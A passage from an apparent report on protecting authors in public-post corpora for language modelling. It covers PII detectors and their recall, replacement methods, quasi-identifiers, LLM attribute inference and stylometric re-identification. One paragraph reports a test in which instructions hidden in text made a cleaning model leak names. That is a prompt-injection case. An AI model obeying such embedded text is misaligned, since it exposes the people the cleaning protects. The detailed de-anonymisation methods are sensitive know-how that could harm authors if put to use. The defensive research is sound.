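Rewriting posts until searches no longer find the originals is more effective against tracing, but it removes much of the personal style that human language modelling is meant to capture. The builder could instead use posts that were never public, such as messages that volunteers donate. No search engine or public archive should contain them, but the builder needs each author's consent and will have far fewer authors. A leak would also do more harm, because the posts were private.

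The easiest way to protect authors in a corpus of public posts is to limit what an attacker learns from a successful match. The attacker can already see the author's current posts on the account page, but learns more if the corpus includes deleted posts, joins accounts from different platforms, or adds labels such as a toxicity score. ISAAC, for example, includes an estimated home region for each of its 527 million posts. A model doesn't need such labels to predict an author's next post, so the builder can leave them out without harming training. To remove deleted posts, the builder has to keep checking the platform, which is possible only while the key or table still exists.

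## Removing personal details from the posts

Replacing an account name with a code does little to protect someone whose posts include their full name and phone number. The corpus builder needs software to find such details and must then choose what to replace them with. Neither step does much about quasi-identifiers, which people include throughout their posts even if they never give a name.

### How detectors find personal details

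The simplest detector is a pattern, a rule that describes what a detail looks like. An email address is easy to recognise from its format alone, but a row of digits could be a phone number, an order number or a bank account. Hsu and Berlin (*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, 2026) explain that rule-based tools therefore confirm a match by checking nearby words for clues.

People's names have no fixed format, so pattern-based cleaning often misses them. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes a corpus from Moltbook, a forum whose users are mostly AI agents. The corpus builders ran Presidio, Microsoft's open detection tool, over 2.66 million pieces of text and masked details in 12,435 of them, mainly cryptocurrency addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. They did not search for people's names, so a post thanking someone by full name would have come through unchanged.

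A trained recogniser learns from labelled examples and uses the surrounding words to identify personal details. One recent example is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*. It is small enough to run on a laptop. For every token, it estimates the probability that the token starts, continues or ends a detail in one of eight categories, then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text. The categories include names, private addresses, phone numbers and dates such as birthdays. Account names that identify a specific person count as names.

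The third method is to prompt a general language model to list the personal details. This handles unusual cases better, but it costs far more per post, and the model may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to clean. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested the summarising step of Clio, Anthropic's system for studying chatbot conversations without exposing private details. When the text included a request to keep a certain term intact, the share of summaries that leaked an easily misread name rose from 3.9 to 18.2 percent.

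The methods miss different things, so combining them makes sense. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, did this for medical records, using a language model that ran on local hardware. The combination found 95.3 percent of the personal details in hospital discharge summaries, 21.5 points more than an established open tool. But when Burkin had the language model double-check its own findings, it rejected a quarter of the genuine ones. A builder who cares most about privacy should therefore remove whatever any detector flags, even if another disagrees.

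### How much the detectors miss

A detector's recall is the share of personal details it finds, and recent figures vary widely. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) used expert-written texts with invented details inserted, and counted a detail as found only if the detector marked exactly the right words. Pham and colleagues tested 12 language models on common American first names and on real but rare names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, company, disease, mineral or bacterium. They also tested three of the better models on real Reddit account names.

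| Test | Detector | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic multilingual text (de Bourcy and colleagues) | Privacy Filter | 98% |
| Synthetic legal and medical questions (de Bourcy and colleagues) | Privacy Filter | 80% |
| Expert-written texts (*An Evaluation Study*) | Patterns and language model combined | 61% |
| The same texts | Language model alone | 44% |
| The same texts | Trained recognisers | 36% |
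| Common first names (Pham and colleagues) | 12 language models | 87–99.6% |
| Rare, easily misread names (Pham and colleagues) | 12 language models | 59–87% |
| Names of the most active Reddit accounts (Pham and colleagues) | 3 language models | 62–87% |
| Reddit account names that look like ordinary words (Pham and colleagues) | 3 language models | 19–37% |

Newer models generally did better on the rare names, so current ones may do better than these figures suggest. The last row matters less if the builder has already searched the posts for every known account name, as the previous section recommends. People with unusual surnames have no similar search to catch what the model misses, and they are less well protected than people with common names such as Emily.

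Informal writing also lacks the clues that detectors depend on. De Bourcy and colleagues found that Privacy Filter caught 92 percent of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "my home landline number", 57 percent of those that came before one, and 32 percent of those with no such phrase. For addresses, the figures were 41, 37 and 21 percent. On a forum, the clue is often in someone else's post, as when one person asks for a number and another replies with just the digits. Grouping posts by author separates the request from the reply, so a builder should run the detector on whole threads first.

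People also write personal details in formats that detectors don't recognise. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) examined real Google searches that had been anonymised under European competition rules. The detector missed phone numbers typed in groups of three digits and many email addresses with formatting mistakes. Thousands of Spanish searches still contained a first name and two surnames, and the researchers identified dozens of private individuals.

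Builders can't tell from published figures what recall to expect on a new corpus, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a personal detail. Jha (2026), in *PIIBench*, merged ten datasets with 48 types of detail and found that none of eight published detectors reached an F1 score of 0.14. Most of the detectors were not built to find most of those types, so the low scores reflect this mismatch more than the detectors' quality. Hsu and Berlin relabelled a popular test set with a language model and rejected 59 to 86 percent of the examples in five categories. One rejected example was a code labelled as a passport number in a sentence that didn't mention passports.

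The remedy is to label a sample of the corpus by hand, which also provides training data. Privacy Filter scored 80 percent on the legal and medical questions before this kind of training, 87 percent after training on 1 percent of the available examples, and 96 percent after training on 10 percent. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), a separate evaluation on 32 datasets, reports that an older recogniser trained on about 500 examples beats the untrained filter on synthetic English text.

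### One missed name is enough

Suppose an author gives their name in $n$ posts and the detector catches each mention with probability $r$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one mention escapes is

$$P = 1 - r^n$$

If a person has written 50 posts that each contain one identifying detail, and a detector catches 98 percent of such details, the chance that it misses at least one is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64 percent, assuming the misses are independent. A single missed detail can identify the person as the writer of all their posts in the corpus, because the posts share an author code.

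| Recall | 1 mention | 10 mentions | 50 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 98% | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

To get the chance below 1 percent for someone with 50 mentions, the detector could miss only about one mention in 5,000.

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect when one text contained several different personal details. The weakest tool tested left 33 percent of texts identifiable when each contained one direct identifier, and 94 percent when each contained five. The formula predicts 86 percent for five.

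A detector's errors are not independent, since one that mistakes a surname for a mineral in one post will probably do so again. In the extreme case, if the detector catches either all 50 mentions of a name or none, only 2 percent of authors are exposed, compared with 64 percent if errors were independent, but each of them is exposed 50 times.

Author links let a program use a name found in one post to search the same author's other posts. If the detector recognises Mirel Okstad's name in any of u4817's posts, the program can search the rest for the full name, the first name alone and spellings that differ by a letter. A list of common short forms will catch some nicknames. The name then remains only if the detector missed it every time. Pham and colleagues found that most models classified at least a tenth of the rare names differently from one sentence to another, so this second search would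 find some of the names the detector missed. Someone should check names that are also ordinary words, such as May and Rose, before the program removes them everywhere.

### What to put in a detail's place

The builder can delete a detail, replace it with a label for its category, or replace it with an invented substitute. This is how each choice changes u4817's June post:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
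| Deletion | Boat trailer still for sale, ask for at the harbour. |
| Category label | Boat trailer still for sale, ask for [NAME] at the harbour. |
| Numbered label | Boat trailer still for sale, ask for [NAME 1] at the harbour. |
| Invented substitute | Boat trailer still for sale, ask for Corin Aldmoor at the harbour. |

Deleting personal details leaves broken sentences, and a model trained on them learns to write the same way. Replacing the details with labels keeps the grammar clear, but using the same label for every name makes the people an author mentions indistinguishable. If u4817 often writes about a sister and a manager by name, the posts no longer show which of them is meant. Giving each person a numbered label that stays the same throughout the author's history solves this, though the model will still learn to write labels in its own text.

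Invented substitutes read most naturally. They also make a missed name harder to spot, because an attacker can't easily tell the real name from the substitutes around it. The builder has the same difficulty when checking the result, so it is worth keeping a temporary record of the changes and deleting it after the checks.

A substitute has to stay the same in all of an author's posts to be useful in an author history. Standard tools may not keep it the same, and *SurrogateShield* (2026) points out that Presidio's generator doesn't guarantee a substitute of the right type. Each author also needs a separate set of substitutes. If "Corin Aldmoor" replaces Mirel Okstad in every author's posts, the shared name shows which authors know the same person.

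*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much removing personal details reduces readability. A language model rated the coherence of chatbot conversations from 1 to 5. The originals scored 4.09, and the versions in which Microsoft's Azure AI PII tool had covered personal details with asterisks scored 3.59. Versions from a method that replaced revealing phrases with vaguer ones scored only 2.98, so ordinary words are not necessarily easier to read than asterisks.

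For author histories, a sensible default is to replace each person's name with the same substitute throughout, and to replace phone numbers, email addresses and street addresses with category labels. The model can learn from how someone writes about a sister across many posts, but a made-up phone number would teach it nothing useful.

### Quasi-identifiers in the Blog Authorship Corpus

LHLC's blog posts come from the Blog Authorship Corpus, which Jonathan Schler, Moshe Koppel and colleagues published in 2006. The corpus labels each blogger with a number instead of a name, and with the gender, age, occupation and star sign from their profile. None of these labels is a direct identifier.

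Together they can still single someone out. Take a corpus of 19,000 bloggers and suppose that 1 percent have a certain occupation, half are women, and 3 percent are 34 years old. If the labels are independent of one another, the expected number of bloggers who match falls quickly:

| What the attacker knows | Expected number of matches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19,000 |
| Occupation | 190 |
| Occupation and gender | 95 |
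| Occupation, gender and age | 2.9 |
| Occupation, gender, age and star sign | 0.24 |

If someone knows that a particular 34-year-old woman is in the corpus and knows her occupation, only about three other people in it match her description. If they also know her star sign, there is roughly a four-in-five chance that nobody else matches. These figures are invented, but rare occupations make real cases like this likely.

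The only woman in a corpus with a given age and occupation may share them with thousands of women outside it. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is in the corpus therefore needs more details, such as a town or an exact date of birth. Krčo and colleagues cite a well-known estimate from 2000 that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87 percent of Americans.

It is easy to leave out labels for users' personal details, but the posts often contain the same information. *SOBR* (Emmery, Miotto and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of 235 million Reddit posts, derives labels for age, gender, nationality, personality and political leaning from what users said about themselves, the tags beside their names and the subreddits where they posted.

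### Inferring details that nobody stated

A language model can also work out attributes that a person never stated. Staab and colleagues showed this in *Beyond Memorization* (2024) by having models infer details such as location and occupation from Reddit comments.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built AutoProfiler, a system that looks for any personal detail, whereas Staab and colleagues had asked about a fixed list of attributes. Several language-model agents divide the work of reading a person's posts in small batches, noting each possible attribute with the evidence for it, and resolving contradictions as the profile grows. For example, the system inferred a person's height from a worry about fitting into a small sports car.

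The two methods can be compared on SynthPAI, a set of invented users whose true attributes are known. With GPT-4, the method of Staab and colleagues identified 73.9 percent of occupations and 80.0 percent of locations correctly, while AutoProfiler identified 95.4 and 88.1 percent. An extractor built on a trained recogniser identified 40.7 and 29.5 percent. Such detectors look for names and places in the text, so they miss an occupation that someone reveals by complaining about work.

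Du and colleagues then ran AutoProfiler on 250 active Reddit users with an average of 857 posts and comments each. Fewer than 5 percent had disclosed an explicit identifier, yet the system inferred an average of 86 attributes per person. The researchers read a sample and judged almost all of the inferences correct, but they had only the posts, so they couldn't confirm that the inferences were true of the users.

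Their Twitter experiment is more relevant to a builder because they first used Azure's tools to mask people, places, addresses, organisations, events and numbers in the tweets. Across six language models, 82 to 91 percent of the attributes that AutoProfiler inferred were still correct. For the celebrities among the 220 users, another language model checked the answers using information from its training, which is weak evidence. For researchers and doctoral students, Du and colleagues themselves checked the answers against public profiles, and 83 to 91 percent were correct. People who write openly about their work may be easier to profile than most, but the result suggests that masking names does not make a posting history anonymous.

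### Tests of sanitised text

Xin and colleagues tested how much someone who already knows a little about a person can still learn from that person's cleaned text. They broke each original text into single facts and gave a simulated attacker reworded versions of three of them. The attacker searched the cleaned dataset for the best match, and a language model compared that match with the original.

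After Azure's tool had removed the personal details, 74 percent of the information was still available, both in medical case descriptions and in chatbot conversations. This figure overstates the privacy risk because it includes harmless facts, which a useful corpus has to keep. By the same measure, 85 percent was available before cleaning, so the tool lowered the figure by only 11 percentage points. In the chatbot data, three known facts were enough to find the right conversation 97 percent of the time before cleaning and 82 percent afterwards.

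Language-model rewriting did better. Staab and colleagues proposed an anonymiser in which one step infers the person's attributes from the text, the next rewrites the parts that revealed them, and the two steps repeat. The version that Xin and colleagues tested reduced correct matches to 65 percent and the available information to 54 percent. Its output scored 3.51 for coherence, which made it only slightly less readable than text that Azure had masked with asterisks.

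The method's weakness is that someone has to specify which attributes it should look for. Krčo and colleagues measured this weakness using invented people based on US census records. Each text contained five quasi-identifiers and, except in the version where details were only implied, a direct identifier such as a phone number. They counted a person as re-identified if a language model could recover a direct identifier, or enough quasi-identifiers to narrow the US population to fewer than about five people. The table shows the share re-identified after cleaning.

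| Cleaning method | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a general instruction | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Repeated rewriting, exact list of 15 attributes | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated rewriting, 5 of the 15 attributes | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Repeated rewriting, Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

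Repeated rewriting with the exact list was by far the best method for details in standard form. It did worse than a single pass with a general instruction when the list was incomplete or general. Azure's good results came partly from deleting a lot of harmless text. Across the one-pass tools, an average of 44 percent of people were still identifiable from details in standard form and 69 percent from details in unusual form.

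When details were only implied, cleaning made little difference, and the attacking model's average success rate fell from 32 to 28 percent. The model, GPT-4.1, often failed to guess these details even from the original text. A stronger model would probably guess more.

The texts were medical appointments, meetings and chatbot sessions of up to 2,000 words, and Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people who were easy to single out. Social-media authors are more varied, but many have far longer posting histories. The tools that the study tested with different numbers of quasi-identifiers all did worse as the number rose. When each text had nine quasi-identifiers and no direct identifiers, 60 percent of people were still identifiable after Presidio had processed the texts.

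No builder can list in advance every detail that might identify someone among 100,000 people, such as a boat, a rare illness or a part in a local play. The builder can at least have the rewriting model read each author's history as a whole, since u4817's dialysis ward is a problem mainly when combined with the town and the half marathon in other posts. Changing "the dialysis ward" to "the hospital" would then protect u4817 more than rewording all five posts a little. Removing details loses some of the author's style, as does rewording posts to defeat searches.

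*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues, more fundamentally, that nobody can write a rule for what counts as private in free text, because that depends on context. Cleaning can therefore reduce the risk by some unknown amount, the paper argues, but can't justify a claim that privacy has been preserved. The later experiments support that view and give a builder some idea of how large the remaining risk is.

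### LHLC's manual checks

Soni and colleagues write that they reviewed each dataset in LHLC, removed user identifiers, and then thoroughly checked by hand that no personally identifiable information remained. They don't name a detector or give a recall figure. They also don't say how many posts they read, how many people read them, or what they found.

They can hardly have read everything. At ten seconds a post, the 7.06 million documents in the training subset would take one person about ten years of full-time work. The checks must therefore have covered a sample, and a sample can't show that nothing remains. If a reader goes through $m$ randomly chosen posts and finds no personal details, the true share of posts with such details could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as about

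$$\frac{3}{m}$$

If a check of 300 posts finds no remaining personal details, the upper limit on the share of posts that still contain them is 1 percent, or about 70,000 posts in the subset. If a check of 10,000 posts finds none, the limit is still about 2,100 posts.

This calculation assumes that readers notice every detail. In a survey by Pham and colleagues, untrained volunteers recognised 97 percent of common names but only about two-thirds of the rare names that language models often misread. Trained readers should do better, but manual checks may miss some of the same details as the software.

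The claim is more plausible if "personally identifiable information" means only direct identifiers, because quasi-identifiers survived similar processing. The blog posts for the age test were curated in a similar way, yet the models could still estimate the bloggers' ages closely.

The paper's appendix also prints tweets with other people's account names intact. These tweets come from existing evaluation sets, not from LHLC, so they aren't evidence that its cleaning failed. But they do show how easily researchers can overlook a mention inside a post, even when they have taken care to remove identifiers from their own corpus.

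## Identifying authors by writing style alone

Even if a builder could remove every name, town and occupation from an author history, the posts would still show the person's writing habits. Stylometry measures these habits to compare authors. An attacker can use it to match a cleaned history to a known account even when the two have no facts in common.

### What stylometry measures

These two invented posts describe the same repair:

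- u4817: "Took the pump apart since it was leaking. Three screws left over. Irregardless, it runs."
- u2093: "I took the pump apart, because it was leaking, and although three screws were left over, it does seem to run."

An unsigned post reads: "Fixed the gate since the hinge was loose. Two nails bent. It shuts."

| Measure | u4817 | u2093 | Unsigned post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 5 | 21 | 4.3 |
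| Commas per 10 words | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 |
| "Since" or "because" | since | because | since |
| Uses "I" | no | yes | no |

The unsigned post is about a gate, but on every measure it is closer to u4817's post than to u2093's. Plenty of people write tersely, so a real comparison needs far more text and more measures.

Function words, such as "the", "since" and "although", are a common measure of style because they reveal little about the subject. For *STEB*, a benchmark of style measures, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) counted 390 function words and 69 phrases such as "instead of". Character sequences, often three to five characters long, capture spellings, word endings and emoji, but also topic words such as "pump". Other measures cover punctuation, capital letters and sentence structure, such as how often someone uses subordinate clauses.

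Each habit provides only a little evidence. Arvind Narayanan's *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) gives the example of "since" and "because", which people use in different proportions. Suppose u4817 chooses "since" 70 percent of the time and other people choose it 40 percent of the time. Each "since" in an unsigned text then favours u4817 by $\log_2(0.7/0.4)$, or 0.8 bits, and each "because" counts against u4817 by 1 bit. If u4817 did write the text, the average gain is about a quarter of a bit per choice. Singling out one person among 100,000 takes $\log_2 100{,}000$, or 16.6 bits. Hundreds of habits together might provide that much, but this one could never do so alone, because thousands of other people also prefer "since".

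### Choosing, comparing and grouping

Researchers use stylometry for three tasks. Attribution means choosing the most likely author of a text from a set of candidates. Verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Clustering means grouping texts or accounts by author without a list of known people, for example to find that one person runs three accounts.

A method can score well at verification and still be poor at attribution. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 50 methods on texts in ten languages. The best verifier had an equal error rate of 7.6 percent, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly accepted 7.6 percent of different-author pairs and wrongly rejected the same percentage of same-author pairs. The test pool held 21,808 candidate texts, so that threshold would produce about 1,650 false matches for every unsigned text. When the same model ranked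 the whole pool, it put a text by the right author in the top five only 25 percent of the time. The error rate also makes the model look better at verification than it is, because many of the different-author pairs are in different languages and easy to reject.

Andrews and Bishop took five runs of 16 comments from each of 5,000 Reddit users and had a clustering algorithm group the runs by author, without giving it the number of users. The groups scored 0.70 for purity, where 1 means that no group mixes two people's comments. An older neural network scored 0.39.

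### Training a style embedding

A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, such that texts by the same author lie close together. Nobody has to choose which habits to measure. Training repeats these steps millions of times:

1. Take two texts by one author, and several texts by other people.
2. Have the network turn each text into a list of numbers.
3. Compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge.
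4. Adjust the network so that the two texts by the same author become more similar and the others less so.

A typical loss for this kind of training is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(x, x^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(s(x, x_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $x$ and $x^{+}$ are the two texts by one author, $s$ is the similarity of their embeddings, and the sum runs over $x^{+}$ and the texts by other people. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. The loss is small only if $x^{+}$ is much more similar to $x$ than any of the other texts.

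Andrews and Bishop trained a network to identify which of 120,601 Reddit users had written a run of comments, then discarded the part that classified users and kept the embedding. They drew the runs from different points in each user's history, so the network had to learn habits that persist over time.

To identify an author, an attacker computes embeddings of each candidate's known text and the unsigned text, then ranks the candidates by similarity. This takes little computation and works for people who weren't in the embedding model's training data. In a small test by Rivera Soto and colleagues, LUAR, a style embedding from 2021, ranked the right author first 83 percent of the time. GPT-5.2, a general language model that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones, did so 59 percent of the time and used more than 750 times as much computation.

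Training a tool to match texts by writing style requires only labels showing which texts share an author. A user-attributed corpus supplies these, and pseudonymous codes work as well as names. Researchers have long used such corpora for this purpose, including the Blog Authorship Corpus. Anyone who publishes a new one therefore exposes the histories in it and also gives others material for building better matching tools. For English Reddit posts, the extra harm from better tools is small because a dataset with 1.07 million Reddit authors, listed by Huang and colleagues, already exists. The harm would be greater for a language or platform without such a dataset.

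### Results from 2012 to 2026

Before 2012, most stylometry studies had tested no more than a few hundred authors. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested 100,000 blogs. They removed signatures and reduced each post to about 1,200 numbers, limiting word counts to function words. They then tried to match three posts to the blog they came from, using an average of 20 posts per author for comparison. Their method ranked the right blog first 20 percent of the time, compared with a one in 100,000 chance for a random guess. For authors with 40 to 50 known posts, it did so 30 to 35 percent of the time.

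Limiting the method to high-confidence guesses raised its precision from 20 to over 80 percent but halved its recall, leaving about 10 percent of authors correctly identified.

In the Reddit test from the section on cleaning, Andrews and Bishop used much less text. They cut each comment to 32 word pieces, so a run of 16 comments had at most 512. From the text alone, their embedding ranked the right user first among 111,396 in 15 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for a simple measure of shared words.

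Recent datasets cover more languages and kinds of writing. *The Million Authors Corpus* (Israeli, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 60 million passages by 1.29 million Wikipedia editors in dozens of languages. *AuthBench* has 153,825 authors but averages fewer than three texts per author. Huang and colleagues tested general-purpose models on it without training them to recognise authors, so their results probably understate what a dedicated attacker could do.

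The best recent results come from Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, published in November. They took 10,000 authors each from Reddit, novels, mailing lists and Wikipedia, all with at least 100 texts of 100 words or more. Their idea is that people have several styles. Someone who writes short jokes in one forum and long explanations in another has an average style that resembles neither. They therefore describe each author $a$ by a mixture:

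$$p(d \mid a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_{a,k}\,\mathcal{N}(d;\, \mu_{a,k}, \Sigma_{a,k})$$

Here $d$ is the embedding of a new text. Each of the author's $K$ styles is a cloud of points with a centre $\mu_{a,k}$ and a spread $\Sigma_{a,k}$, and $\pi_{a,k}$ is the share of the author's texts in that style. Yadav and colleagues fitted the clouds to 50 texts per author and used 25 more to choose $K$. Two or more styles fitted best for 79 percent of authors.

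With the best embedding, the mixture ranked the right author of a single text among the top eight of 40,000 in 78 percent of cases. A single cloud per author reached 76 percent, and comparing the new text with each author's most similar known text reached 71 percent. (The paper's main text puts this last method near zero, but the table in its appendix gives 71 percent.) The mixture's advantage is modest, and the embedding matters much more, since the same mixture reached only 57 percent with LUAR and 8 percent with 96 grammatical features.

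| Test | Candidates | Known text per candidate | Unsigned text | Right author found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | 100,000 blogs | About 20 posts | 3 posts | 20% first, 35% in top 20 |
| Andrews and Bishop, text only | 111,396 Reddit users | 16 short comments | 16 short comments | 15% first, 29% in top 8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 21,808 texts | 1 text | 1 text | 26% in top 5 |
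| Yadav and colleagues | 40,000 authors | 50 texts of 100+ words | 1 text of 100+ words | 78% in top 8 |

The tests differ in almost every respect, so these figures don't reliably measure progress. They do suggest that having plenty of text by a known author makes up for the unsigned text being short.

### Whether the matches are about style or topic

Software that appears to identify authors by style may be matching posts by subject instead, since a person who writes about sailing in March will probably do so again in April. There are signs that this happens a lot. In the test by Andrews and Bishop, the names of the subreddits alone identified users as often as the text alone, at 15 percent. On *AuthBench*, the best method for each type of text ranked the right author in the top five for 84 percent of research papers but only 9 percent of media reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest that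 personal habits are more regular in some kinds of writing, but subject could also explain the gap, because researchers tend to stay in one field while reviewers move from film to film. The novels used by Yadav and colleagues raise a similar doubt, because known and unsigned passages from the same book can share characters and places.

Rivera Soto and colleagues tested whether embeddings can separate style from subject. In the simplest test, an embedding has to match a text with another in the same style on a different subject, rather than with one on the same subject in a different style. A version of LUAR passed 11 percent of the time. StyleDistance, an embedding trained on artificial examples to ignore subject matter, passed 44 percent of the time. But LUAR was far better than StyleDistance at finding authors in large pools, where subject is a useful clue.

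Researchers control for topic by choosing texts where topic is unhelpful or misleading. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) used texts by people who wrote in both a statistics community and one about academic life. Methods that rely on topic tend to mistake different people writing about the same topic for one author, and one person writing about different topics for two. The table shows how far accuracy falls under several controls. The scores for pairs are the chance that a same-author pair looks more similar than a different-author pair, so guessing would score 50 percent. STAR is an embedding trained on social media, blogs and books, and CISR is an embedding trained on texts by the same author about different topics.

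| Control | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic gives no help | Pairs, STAR (Rivera Soto and colleagues) | 88% | 58% |
| Topic gives no help | Pairs, CISR (Rivera Soto and colleagues) | 79% | 66% |
| Different subreddits | Author in top 8 (Yadav and colleagues) | 75% | 68% |
| A different blog by the same person | Blog ranked first (Narayanan and colleagues) | 20% | 12% |

The result for STAR suggests that most of its apparent skill at comparing pairs came from topic. The drop between subreddits is much smaller, perhaps because a person can discuss the same subject in different subreddits, such as the same boat in two sailing forums. That test also covered only 2,669 authors, all of whom wrote in at least ten subreddits.

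The 2012 result for different blogs is harder to explain by topic, because the method measured function words and grammar. Narayanan and colleagues found about 2,000 pairs of blogs through Google profiles that listed more than one blog, then searched for the second blog in each pair among all the others. Limiting the method to high-confidence guesses raised precision to over 50 percent and halved recall, to about 6 percent.

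Identification is even harder across platforms, because people adapt their writing to each platform's length limits and customs. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) found that accuracy dropped steeply when they compared the same people's blogs, tweets and Reddit comments. Andrews and Bishop applied their Reddit embedding to Wikipedia editors suspected of running several accounts. After further training, it classified 72 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but the test had only 54 cases.

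Better training is reducing that protection. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) describes a system in which one model makes a shortlist and a second reorders it. The training normally used for search teaches the second model to reward shared topics, which is misleading when an author writes about different things in different places. With training examples chosen to avoid this, the share of texts with the right author in the top eight rose by 22 and 34 percentage points on two difficult benchmarks.

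Style also changes over time. Yadav and colleagues fitted their model to each author's earliest 50 texts and tested it on later ones. On Reddit and mailing lists, the probability it gave to the right author fell sharply within 24 months. These authors had moved to a new style that was about as consistent as the old one, so an attacker with recent posts could recognise them again. If a corpus covers ten years of someone's posts, an attacker can match it with their writing from any part of that decade.

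The objection that matches may come from topic rather than style is only partly reassuring for people building a corpus, because an attacker will use both punctuation and subjects such as sailing to identify an author. If topic does help identify authors, people who write about different subjects under different accounts are better protected. If matches depend mostly on topic, changing someone's punctuation will achieve little.

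### Searching without a list of candidates

All the figures above come from tests in which the right author was among the candidates, but an attacker with an anonymous text may have no list of candidates. Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested that situation on news articles in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*. Their method, SALA, gives a language model twelve measures of each text, such as average sentence length, punctuation count and the share of words that appear only once. The model judges how likely two texts are to have the same author.

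First, the system had to find candidates through web searches and the language model's knowledge. Its list of 20 possible authors included the right one for 1.2 percent of articles, and the full procedure never identified anyone correctly. Zhang and Zhang then gave it a database of journalists with samples of their work. The right author was now among the 20 candidates for 78 percent of articles, and the system ranked that person first for 7.8 percent and in the top three for 15.6 percent.

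It did better when the attacker already had suspects. In these tests, half the articles came from people who were not suspects. The table gives F1 scores.

| Suspects | 10 samples each | 200 samples each | 500 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

With ten suspects and all the measures, the score was 0.36. The improvement from adding more samples levelled off at about 300 per person.

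SALA probably isn't the strongest attack available. Several of its measures are raw counts, which depend on an article's length as well as its author. News articles also pass through editors, who remove some of the habits that a forum post would keep. Zhang and Zhang compared SALA with a general text embedding, which did no better than guessing when there was one suspect. They didn't compare it with a style embedding such as LUAR.

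The attack's failure without a database of candidate authors offers little protection to people who post on public platforms. The Reddit archives described in the section on account names contain billions of comments already sorted by account, so an attacker doesn't have to find candidates one web search at a time.

### Long histories and large pools

Accuracy depends heavily on how much text there is. These are the best results on *AuthBench* for texts of different lengths:

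| Length of text | Right author in top 5 |
|---|---|
| 1–10 tokens | 19% |
| 11–100 tokens | 22% |
| 101–500 tokens | 44% |
| More than 500 tokens | 54% |

Huang and colleagues caution that length, language and type of writing vary together in their data, so length may not explain the whole difference. Still, one would expect longer texts to make authors easier to identify. From five choices between "since" and "because", an attacker can estimate a person's preference only to within about 20 percentage points either way, but with 100 choices the margin shrinks to about 5.

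Multiplying the number of candidates by ten makes the attacker's task harder, but adds only $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, to the evidence needed. Each further post can add to the evidence available. If each of u4817's posts favours u4817 over another candidate by half a bit on average, fifty posts provide 25 bits, enough in principle to single out one person among 33 million. Real posts provide less, because they repeat the same habits and a person's style drifts, but a pool of 100,000 is still weak protection for someone with hundreds of posts.

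LHLC has more than enough text per author for these methods to work. Its average Reddit author has about 6,300 tokens in the training subset, at least twelve times the text that Andrews and Bishop used on each side of a match. Its average Twitter author has about 3,300 tokens across 120 tweets. The posts are shorter than those in the November 2026 tests, so the 78 percent result may not apply to LHLC, but an attacker can combine many short posts into one sample.

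If a corpus contains public posts in their original wording, an attacker hardly needs stylometry to find the source account, because matching the text against an archive is easier and more reliable. Style matters more when the builder has reworded the posts or collected them privately. It also matters for finding an author's other accounts, including ones created after the corpus was published. An attacker who has matched u4817's history to a public account could use the rest of that history to recognise the same person behind a new, anonymous account.

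Matching on this scale also links many bloggers to blogs they didn't write. Suppose 1,000 of LHLC's 19,525 bloggers have a second blog somewhere in an attacker's pool. At the 2012 rates for different blogs, a method that reports only high-confidence matches would correctly match about 60 of them and mismatch somewhat fewer. The other 18,525 bloggers have no second blog in the pool, so any match for them would be false. If the method matched 1 percent of them, it would add 185 errors, and about four-fifths of all its matches would be wrong. An attacker can reduce that share by checking each match for shared facts, such as a town or a job, which a language model can do much faster than a person.

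## Language models that match or name authors

Comparing facts used to be the slow part of identifying someone, because nobody can read 89,000 profiles to find two that describe the same person. Language models can do this, and two studies from 2026 measured how often they match or name authors correctly. In February, Lermen and colleagues had models match profiles from one source with profiles from another. The later study gave a model one text and asked it to name the author.

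### The Netflix Prize attack

Lermen and colleagues compared their method with one from the 2000s. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It replaced each subscriber's name with a number but kept the star ratings and their dates, so the dataset resembled a set of author histories without the writing.

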